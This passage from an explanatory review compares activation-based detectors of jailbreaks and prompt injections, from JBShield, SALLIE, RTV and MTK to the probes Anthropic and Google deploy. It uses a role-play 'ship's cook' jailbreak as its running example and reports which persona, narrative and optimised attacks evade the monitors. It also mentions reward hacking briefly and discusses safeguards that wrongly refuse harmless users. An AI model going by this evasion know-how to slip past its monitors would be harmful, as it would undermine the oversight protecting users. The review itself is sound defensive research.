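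This rule makes sense for role-play. If the crew asks the ship's cook for something dangerous, the prompt should produce both signals. If the crew asks for fish stew instead, it should produce only the jailbreak signal. A dangerous request without the role-play should produce only the harm signal, and the model can refuse it without help. The rule depends on the two directions measuring harm and jailbreaking, but a direction built from jailbreak prompts could also reflect their length or vocabulary.

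JBShield needs about 30 examples from each family of jailbreak and is designed for an operator who knows which family to expect. On Llama 3 8B, its accuracy ranged from 77% to 100% across nine kinds of attack. But it misses a jailbreak if either signal is absent, and prompts optimised against the detector evaded it almost every time.

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, did not choose the signals in advance. For each layer, they stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-way array, with one dimension for the prompts, one for the token positions and one for the coordinates of each activation. They then approximated the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

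*x*(*n*, *t*, *d*) ≈ *a*₁(*n*) *b*₁(*t*) *c*₁(*d*) + … + *a*₂₀(*n*) *b*₂₀(*t*) *c*₂₀(*d*)

Here *x*(*n*, *t*, *d*) is coordinate *d* of the activation at token *t* of prompt *n*. Each pattern has a weight *b* for every token position and a weight *c* for every coordinate, and *a* is how strongly a given prompt shows the pattern. If a prompt has strength 2 for some pattern, and the pattern's weights at one token and one coordinate are 0.5 and 3, the pattern adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 to the value of *x* there. A small classifier uses each prompt's 20 strengths, which the researchers call latent factors, to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones.

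The classifier had high F1 scores on all eight models, and the two kinds of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers. However, it is doubtful that the classifier detects a failure of refusal, because four of the models had little or no refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. Three were base models, and one was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. If the prompts are just as easy to separate in these four, the classifier probably detects the text of jailbreak prompts, such as mentions of characters and rules. It may even detect their length, since token position is one of the array's dimensions.

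Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to disrupt jailbreaks. On the Llama model without refusals, they estimated at each layer the probability that the prompt was a jailbreak, and skipped the layer if the probability was above 0.7. They tested this on only 200 prompts:

| What the system skipped | Jailbreak prompts that still got harmful answers | Harmless prompts with disrupted answers |
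|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 22 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Attention only | 39 of 100 | 8 of 100 |

Skipping layers stopped 78% of jailbreaks, but with so few prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 85%. A jailbreak counted as stopped even if the answer was incoherent, so some of the success may come from breaking the model's output. Kadali and Papalexakis give no figure for the same model with every layer left in, and they did not try skipping an equal number of random layers, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on finding the right layers.

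Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were persona or role-play prompts. The researchers suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that they still have some influence after the model loses a few layers. If so, the ship's cook prompt, which emphasizes staying in character, may be among the harder ones to disrupt this way.

### SALLIE's nearest neighbours

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector that compares each new prompt with stored examples. The examples include about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 attacks, some of them text and some images. The attacks are jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override those of the application using the model.

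At each of several neighbouring layers, SALLIE takes the activation at the last token and finds the stored examples most similar to it. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that are attacks, and the final score is the average over the layers. For text on Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model, it uses five neighbours and a threshold of 0.65. If four, three and five of the neighbours at three layers were attacks, the layers would score 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so SALLIE would flag the prompt. (The real version averages over 16 layers.)

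The researchers tested SALLIE on three small models that accept both text and images. They compared it with other methods, including RCS-KCD, another nearest-neighbour detector that reads activations, and two commercial language models that simply read the input and judged whether it was an attack. These are the results for text:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Harmless text flagged |
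|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 0.2% |
| RCS-KCD on Phi-3.5 | 17% | 0% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 7% | 1% | 0% |

On text, the two judges did better than every detector that read activations, so access to a model's internal state does not guarantee a better detector than one that reads the words. SALLIE had an advantage on images. On Phi-3.5, it caught all 646 visual attacks but also flagged 11% of the harmless images. Gemini missed 38% of the visual jailbreaks and 75% of the visual injections.

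The jailbreak figures may mostly measure how well each method spots an openly harmful request, which would make them weak evidence about wrappers. The test used 313 examples from a collection called StrongREJECT. That collection's list of plainly worded forbidden questions is the same size, so those questions may be the examples.

A threshold set using one kind of harmless text can produce many more false alarms on other kinds. Azov and colleagues set each threshold so that no more than 0.1% of harmless validation prompts would exceed it, but SALLIE on Gemma flagged 6% of new harmless text. Almost all the harmless text they used to set the threshold was exam questions, while the test used general instructions, factual questions and hotel reviews. SALLIE on Gemma flagged 11%, 7% and 0% of these respectively.

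SALLIE's miss rate varied just as much, so an average over many attacks can hide a complete failure on one of them. On Gemma, it caught 99% of the visual injections from one source and none of the 140 from another. On Phi-3.5, it caught all the injections from both sources.

SALLIE adds a modest delay. For a 1,000-token text, running the model and searching for neighbours took 217 milliseconds in total on Gemma, 712 on Phi-3.5 and 260 on SmolVLM2, of which the search took 43, 420 and 44 milliseconds. If SALLIE reads the same model that will answer, that model has to process the prompt anyway, so the extra delay could be close to the search time. JailGuard, which makes eight altered copies of each input and compares the model's answers, took about 12.9 seconds in the researchers' reproduction, although on different hardware.

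### RTV, which uses no jailbreak examples

Detectors built from known attacks can miss new types of jailbreak, as Kirch and colleagues' probes often did when a type was missing from their training data. Derya and Sunar's detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), avoids this problem. It is built from only harmless prompts and openly harmful ones, and it flags prompts that resemble neither group.

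They built it for Llama 3 8B as follows:

1. Take 100 harmless prompts and 100 openly harmful ones, and compute a refusal direction from their average activations at each of three layers (18, 25 and 32).
2. For each prompt, measure the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at each of the last five tokens. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, which they call the prompt's fingerprint.
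3. Find the average fingerprint of each group and how much the fingerprints vary around it.
4. Measure how far a new prompt's fingerprint is from each group, and use the smaller distance as its score.
5. Flag the prompt if its score is above the threshold that 5% of the calibration prompts exceed.

The distance in the fourth step is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a fingerprint is for a group:

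*d*(*f*) = √[(*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)]

Here *f* is the new fingerprint, *μ* is the group's average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. When the numbers vary independently, the formula amounts to counting standard deviations from the average.

Suppose a fingerprint had two numbers instead of 15. Harmless prompts average (0.3, 0.2), with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.05. A new prompt at (0, 0) is 3 standard deviations below the first average and 4 below the second, so its distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Harmful prompts average (−0.4, −0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each number. The new prompt is 4 and 5 standard deviations from those averages, so its distance is √(16 + 25), or about 6.4. Its score is the smaller distance, 5. With 100 prompts in each group, the threshold was about 4.7, so RTV would flag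 the new prompt.

In this example the prompt is suspicious because it falls between the two groups. Derya and Sunar found the same pattern in prompts they had optimised to get past JBShield. At layer 18, the optimised prompts had cosines near zero, between the positive values of harmless prompts and the negative values of harmful ones. By layer 32, they had moved towards the harmful group.

RTV caught all 164 of these optimised prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% at a rate of 1%. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy, because the researchers designed RTV after studying how this attack looks inside the model. Reading several layers also added less than its name suggests, since a version that read only layer 18 still caught 97.6% of the prompts. When the researchers optimised new prompts against RTV itself, 7% got past it and obtained harmful help, and the search took about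 13 times as many steps.

They also tested RTV on nine standard attacks, using 50 prompts for each and no examples of any of them for calibration. It caught every prompt from five of the attacks. The table shows two of those and the four attacks where it missed some:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 91% | 96% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| GCG suffixes | 98% | 88% |
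| PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request | 77% | 58% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |

The comparison is rough because the JBShield figures probably come from a different sample. A single run on 50 prompts can only give even percentages, and most of the JBShield figures are odd numbers.

The attacks most relevant to wrappers like the ship's cook prompt are prompts collected online, many in the style of DAN, and similar prompts generated by AutoDAN. RTV did well on the prompts collected online but missed more than a quarter of the AutoDAN prompts. Derya and Sunar think it misses prompts whose representations are close to those of the harmless group.

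RTV would also miss a jailbreak that looked openly harmful at those 15 points but still got an answer, because it deliberately lets openly harmful prompts through on the assumption that the model will refuse them. This could matter for jailbreaks that override a signal of harm without hiding it.

### MTK, which follows a prompt through the layers

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, MTK, that also looks for unusual prompts, but compares each prompt with its neighbours instead of using the refusal direction. MTK stores 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones. At every layer, it ranks all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt's last-token activation, nearest first, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

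If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5, the lowest possible. If the 40 nearest prompts are harmful and the next ten are harmless, the harmless prompts' ranks are 41 to 50 and the average is 45.5. Repeating this at each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers gives a list of 32 averages, which is the prompt's path through the model.

An anomaly detector called an isolation forest then tests whether the path is unusual. It is trained only on the paths of harmless prompts, which it splits at random into smaller and smaller groups. An unusual path takes fewer splits to separate from the others than an ordinary one.

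Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts in all layers. AutoDAN jailbreak prompts were closer to harmful prompts in the middle layers, around 16 to 20, and moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. This would fit a model that detects the harm and then prepares to answer anyway, although distances between prompts can also reflect topic and style.

Zhang and colleagues built MTK without using any jailbreaks and tested it on ten attacks and four models. Its average AUROC for each model was between 0.923 and 0.953, and it had the best score in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. The next best method on three of the models was SelfDefend, which uses another language model to judge the prompt and averaged about 0.85. MTK scored between 0.909 and 0.990 on AutoDAN and prompts collected online, the two sets closest to the ship's cook prompt.

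A high AUROC can hide weak performance at the strict thresholds that a busy service might need. For GCG suffixes, the researchers also gave the share of attacks caught at several false-positive rates, along with results for HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a direction for refusal:

| False-positive rate | MTK | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
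| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% |

Allowing one false alarm in 20 harmless prompts, MTK catches nearly all of these attacks. Allowing one in 1,000, it misses four-fifths of them.

The researchers also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one about baking a cake in the shape of a bomb. On Llama 2 7B, with a threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of the dangerous-sounding ones, while SelfDefend flagged 55%. MTK's low rate shows that it does not just react to words like "bomb".

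However, a quarter of MTK's stored harmless prompts were of this alarming kind and came from the same collection as the test prompts, which helped it. Giving similar examples to the other detectors usually reduced their false alarms but often made them miss more attacks, so the extra examples don't fully explain MTK's advantage. Some of the stored harmful requests also came from the same dataset, AdvBench, as the requests inside the test jailbreaks, although the paper says the two sets came from different datasets. When the researchers drew the stored prompts from only one harmless and one harmful dataset at a time, the average AUROC on Llama 2 7B was 0.880.

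MTK still caught 76% of prompts optimised to evade it on Llama 2 7B and 85% on Vicuna 7B, while four other detectors caught between 0% and 28%. Attackers would find it difficult to optimise against the ranks directly because the ranks change in jumps rather than smoothly. The researchers acknowledge that a better attack might still produce a path that looks harmless at every layer.

### What the scores measure

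Some of these five detectors respond to harm or refusal, and others to any resemblance to known attacks, but none measures which character the model is playing.

| Detector | Examples it needs | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts | Signs of harm together with signs of a jailbreak |
| Latent factors (Kadali and Papalexakis) | Harmless and jailbreak prompts | Resemblance to known jailbreak prompts |
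| SALLIE | Harmless inputs and attacks | Resemblance to known attacks |
| RTV | Harmless and harmful prompts | An unusual position along the refusal directions |
| MTK | Harmless and harmful prompts | An unusual path between harmless and harmful prompts |

RTV and MTK both detect abnormality, but they measure it differently. RTV can detect only changes in the cosines between activations and its refusal directions, and those directions may mix harm with refusal. MTK measures how close activations are to each other, which could depend on harm, topic, language or form.

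A wrapper can trigger any of these detectors, but a detection does not show whether the model represents itself as a ship's cook. A projection onto the Assistant Axis would measure the model's character more directly, but it would probably flag a lot of harmless role-play.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates the goal of a request from its framing. In the ship's cook prompt, the goal is to get the dangerous information, and the framing is the story about the galley and its crew. A detector that separated the two could, in principle, recognise the same dangerous goal in another story, or the same story around a harmless goal. Its accuracy would depend on how distinctly the model represents goal and framing, which may overlap because a villain's story also suggests something about what the user wants.

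GAVEL applies explicit rules to patterns of activation. A rule could, for example, require both a sign of role-play and a sign of harm before raising an alarm. JBShield does something similar with its two signals, but an operator can read and change GAVEL's explicit rules. Errors in the signals still limit how accurate a rule can be.

### The same wrapper with a harmless request

The most important control for these detectors is to test them on harmless requests inside the same wrappers. Most tests compare wrapped harmful requests with plain harmless ones, which differ in both the wrapper and the harmfulness of the request. A detector could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by detecting only the wrapper.

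Suppose a detector gives these results on 100 prompts of each kind:

| Request | Flagged without the wrapper | Flagged with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2 | 90 |
| Harmful | 5 | 95 |

Inside the wrapper, the detector flags harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, so it has learned to recognise the ship's cook wrapper itself. The usual test would not reveal this, and would give a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the detector flagged only 5 of the wrapped harmless requests, the same 95% would be evidence that it detects harmful use of the wrapper.

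None of the results above include this comparison. Azov and colleagues come close for prompt injections, where each malicious input has a harmless counterpart from the same source, but they have no such pairs for jailbreaks. SALLIE's stored text jailbreaks include 1,270 prompts collected online, while its harmless text is mostly ordinary instructions. SALLIE could therefore learn the style of online jailbreaks and nothing about the requests inside them.

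RTV's perfect scores on Zulu and Base64 raise the same question, because the harmless prompts in its calibration and test sets all came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. RTV might flag a harmless question in Zulu just as readily as a harmful one, and nobody has reported how often it does. If it flags most harmless Zulu questions, it is detecting an unfamiliar language rather than a jailbreak.

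MTK's test of alarming words covers the opposite case, a harmless request that sounds harmful and has no wrapper. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms still occur on complex harmless prompts, including role-play and sarcasm, but they give no rate.

The control may be difficult for detectors because of which tokens they read. JBShield, SALLIE and MTK read the last token of the prompt, and RTV reads the last five. In a chat format, the final tokens are usually the assistant-start tokens. In the successful jailbreaks that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was much weaker at those tokens than at the request itself.

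A detector that reads only the end of the prompt may therefore get plenty of information about the wrapper but little about the request. Activations there still differed somewhat between dangerous and harmless requests, and a good classifier might use that difference. Reading the request's own tokens looks more promising for telling a dangerous question from one about fish stew, provided the request is in plain words and the system can find it in a long prompt.

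Flagging a wrapped harmless request is not always a mistake. Some wrappers have no obvious use except to switch off a model's rules, and an operator might reasonably block them whatever the question is. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that a wrapper about attacks can lead to harmful answers to harmless requests, so whoever runs the control should check the answers as well as the requests. They should also report results separately for wrappers with ordinary uses, such as a novelist's request for a ship's cook who never breaks character.

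## Would an activation detector hold up in real use?

Researchers usually test detectors on sets of prompts where attacks are common. On a public chat service, almost every prompt is harmless, so even a detector with a small false-positive rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. The service also has to pay for every check it runs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reported running activation detectors on real traffic and described how they deal with both problems.

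### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are jailbreaks. Its detector catches 95% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts. It therefore raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. Reviewing all 10,094 alarms at two minutes each would take about 336 hours.

Catching all 100 jailbreaks would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1.0%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would help much more, reducing false alarms to about 1,000 and raising the share of correct alarms to 8.7%.

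The service could also run another check on the flagged prompts. If this check is as accurate as the detector and its errors are independent of the detector's, it keeps about 90 of the 95 jailbreaks and 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. About 47% of the prompts still flagged are then jailbreaks, although the service misses ten jailbreaks instead of five.

Assuming independence is optimistic because two checks tend to make mistakes on the same prompts. Both could wrongly flag a novelist's question about how a poisoner might avoid suspicion. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts it received, instead of 1%, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 8% of the alarms would be correct.

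### The cost of reading activations

A linear probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number. A separate text classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, or two million times as many, because a language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The probe needs so few because the model that answers the user has already computed the activations.

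Probes in real systems can be larger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 46 layers at once. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, which is still about 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a text classifier with 4 billion parameters. A service can therefore run a probe on everything and use the text classifier only on what the probe flags.

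### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first defence of this kind checked only text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

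Some attacks still worked because the prompt and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. They reduced the compute by first screening traffic with a smaller text classifier, and then reduced it much further by replacing that smaller classifier with a linear probe.

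In the final system, the probe scores the exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −4 give 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so the text classifier can cancel the probe's alarm.

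Training the probe was difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange may begin with the same chemistry lesson as a harmless one, so a probe trained to call every token of the harmful exchange harmful would learn to flag the lesson. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, then weighted each position's training error by the exponential of its average score. If two positions score 3 and −2, their weights are about 20.1 and 0.14, so more than 99% of the weight goes to the first. Low scores on the lesson in a harmful exchange therefore add almost nothing to the training error, while a high score in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

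The researchers compared the four systems on compute use, robustness and refusals. The compute figures are relative to their own version of the original pair of classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
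| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. In its own comparison, however, the original design refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the one with the probe. The probe's clearest benefit is its low cost, as Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

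The 0.05% final flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. In a million prompts, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags, so the second stage clears more than 99% of the prompts it receives.

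Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any real attacks. If 100 of the million prompts were attacks and the system caught them all, 100 of its 500 flags, or 20%, would be right. That is far better than 0.9%, but most of the flags would still be wrong. The researchers do not report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

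To test robustness, Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a method that made the model answer eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody obtained all eight answers at that level of detail.

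A rate based on one discovery is imprecise. At the original system's rate, participants would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in the same number of attempts, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a field, for the version with two text classifiers. They needed substantial effort and automated tools, but their success suggests that bounty results can understate what a determined attacker can do.

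### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use only activations from the user's input, at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so harmless text can outweigh a harmful request. Suppose ten tokens score 5 and all the others score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.994 in a prompt of 10,000. In the researchers' tests, the averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

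Using the highest-scoring tokens instead prevents this dilution, but a long prompt contains many more tokens that might score highly by accident. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text and judging whether it was an attack:

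| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Flash reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
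| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The attacks in the last row are the most similar to the ship's cook prompt, and the selected probe missed twice as many of them as Flash did. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, which include mechanical changes such as added suffixes. Its training set contained neither kind of attack.

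The selected probe would also raise about 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary short prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined it with a language model. They use the probe's result alone when its score is very low or very high, and send the prompts in between to the language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, the probe can clear an exchange but cannot block one without the text classifier.

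With Flash as the second stage, the combination had a lower error score than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The score also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a detector can score well and still miss many attacks. The researchers write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had lower error scores than any probe.

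Google has since added probes that detect misuse to public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed this work. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes raise false alarms.

### Monitors in other deployed models

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers for sensitive domains. These classifiers can intervene while the model is running. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the classifiers pause the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added them to detect cyber abuse.

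OpenAI also reports in the system card that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. This figure covers all the safeguards together, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the activation classifiers are. A system that blocks more also tends to block more innocent work. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards cause friction for harmless users and lets them retry a prompt on a less capable model.

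The public evidence on Anthropic's newer models is less direct. NeuralTrust reports that Claude Opus 5's cyber safeguards run a probe on all traffic and escalate flagged conversations to a language model classifier. This design resembles the one Cunningham and colleagues tested.

These monitors look for harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on exchanges labelled for harm, Google's looks for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's covers sensitive domains. None of the three developers describes measuring which character the model is playing.

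A probe that detects harmful content should work fairly well against persona jailbreaks that state the request openly. In the wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the activations at the request's own tokens kept most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. A probe that covers the whole exchange can also check the model's answer. If the model, playing a ship's cook, starts giving dangerous instructions, the activations on those words may show harmful content even if the wrapper hid it earlier. If the cook only explains how to make fish stew, there should be nothing to flag.

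### Fiction, role-play and emotional conversations

A monitor based on the Assistant Axis would be much more likely to flag ordinary users by mistake. Lu and colleagues found that models drift away from the Assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and when users ask them to play a character. If 2% of prompts came from such conversations and the monitor flagged half of them, these alone would produce 10,000 alarms per million prompts, about as many as the 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example. Many would involve people who were upset and looking for support, for whom a sudden refusal could be particularly harmful.

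These false alarms would do less harm if the detector triggered a mild response, such as activation capping. Capping might make a story worse, but it wouldn't end a conversation about grief.

Wording and tone can also cause errors in content probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that its probe flagged a sentence about carrying a food delivery out through an emergency exit, apparently because of the word "emergency". Jokes about serious subjects lowered the probe's scores. A crime novel could plausibly cause either error, since it may describe a poisoning in alarming words or treat it as comedy.

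Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues report a separate false-alarm rate for fiction or role-play. Their closest results are for specialists with legitimate requests. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, although each refused 0.1% of general conversations. Google's selected probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, almost ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. A low average can therefore hide a high rate for people whose work or writing most resembles an attack, who may well include novelists.

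### Long conversations

A monitor that checks an answer as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it makes an independent decision every 16 tokens, with a 0.001% chance of a false alarm each time. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, it makes 6,250 decisions, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6%. Real decisions are not independent, but a threshold that works for short chats may still cause false alarms in too many long ones.

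Missed attacks are a problem too. In the Gemini tests, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, three times its rate for short attacks. Its training data included only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help. Cunningham and colleagues limited their offline comparison of probes and text classifiers to 20,000 tokens, far fewer than a long session with a coding agent can contain.

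### New models and access to activations

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. When a developer replaces or retrains that model, the same concept may lie along a different direction, so the developer has to check the probe, reset its threshold and probably retrain it. A text classifier can stay in place because its input is still ordinary text, although it may need new examples if the new model writes differently.

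Retraining a linear probe takes little work if the developer still has the labelled exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues used about a quarter of theirs and found that more did not help. They also found that recomputing the activations during training was faster than storing and loading them. Kramár and colleagues found that including long prompts multiplied the compute needed for training by 22, so they looked for a design that could be trained on short prompts alone.

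Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations. A company that uses a closed model through an online interface generally receives only text, so it has to rely on the model's developer to run the probe. With an open model, anyone can add a probe, but someone running a private copy can also leave it out.

A company can partly avoid these problems by running a second model that it controls. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, did this to detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. Its probes read the activations of a smaller "sidecar" model running alongside the main one. The sidecar doesn't need retraining when the main model changes, but running it takes more compute than probing activations the main model already produces. The sidecar's activations also can't reveal whether the main model is about to refuse, because they only show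 how the sidecar processes the text.

Attackers who know how a detector works can weaken it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Comparison with classifiers that read only text

A model computes its activations from the text, so they contain no additional facts about what the user wrote. They do contain the results of the model's processing, which a probe can use with very little compute. A text classifier, by contrast, has to process the text again from the beginning.

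How much this saves depends on the probe. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate text classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. Cunningham and colleagues' improved probe did better. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attackers, it beat their smaller text classifier and almost matched the one built from Haiku 4.5.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers, so their mistakes overlapped less. This brings the system somewhat closer to the independent checks in the base-rate example. The researchers used their test data to choose how to weight the scores, which favours the combinations, but weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier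 equally worked almost as well. McKenzie and colleagues also found that averaging a probe's score with a text classifier's helped, even when the text classifier was the weaker of the two.

Activations may be most useful when the visible text leaves out something that affects the model's behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes caught cases of reward hacking that monitors of the model's written reasoning missed. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers intended. It is a different problem from jailbreaking, but probes might have the same advantage when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention that a request is harmful.

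When the harmful content is plain in the text, a probe may be no more accurate than a good text classifier, as in Azov and colleagues' tests of commercial language models. A probe also adds little if the jailbreak keeps the model from representing the harm internally, because the probe then has little to detect. A separate classifier that never receives the wrapper as instructions, or reads only the finished answer, could still detect the harm.

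A probe can also miss attacks that the model recognises when asked to look for them. In the Gemini study, Flash missed 21% of the narrative attacks when the researchers asked it to judge the text, while the selected probe, which read Flash's activations, missed 42%. Either the layer that the probe read lacked the relevant information, or the probe had not learned to use it.
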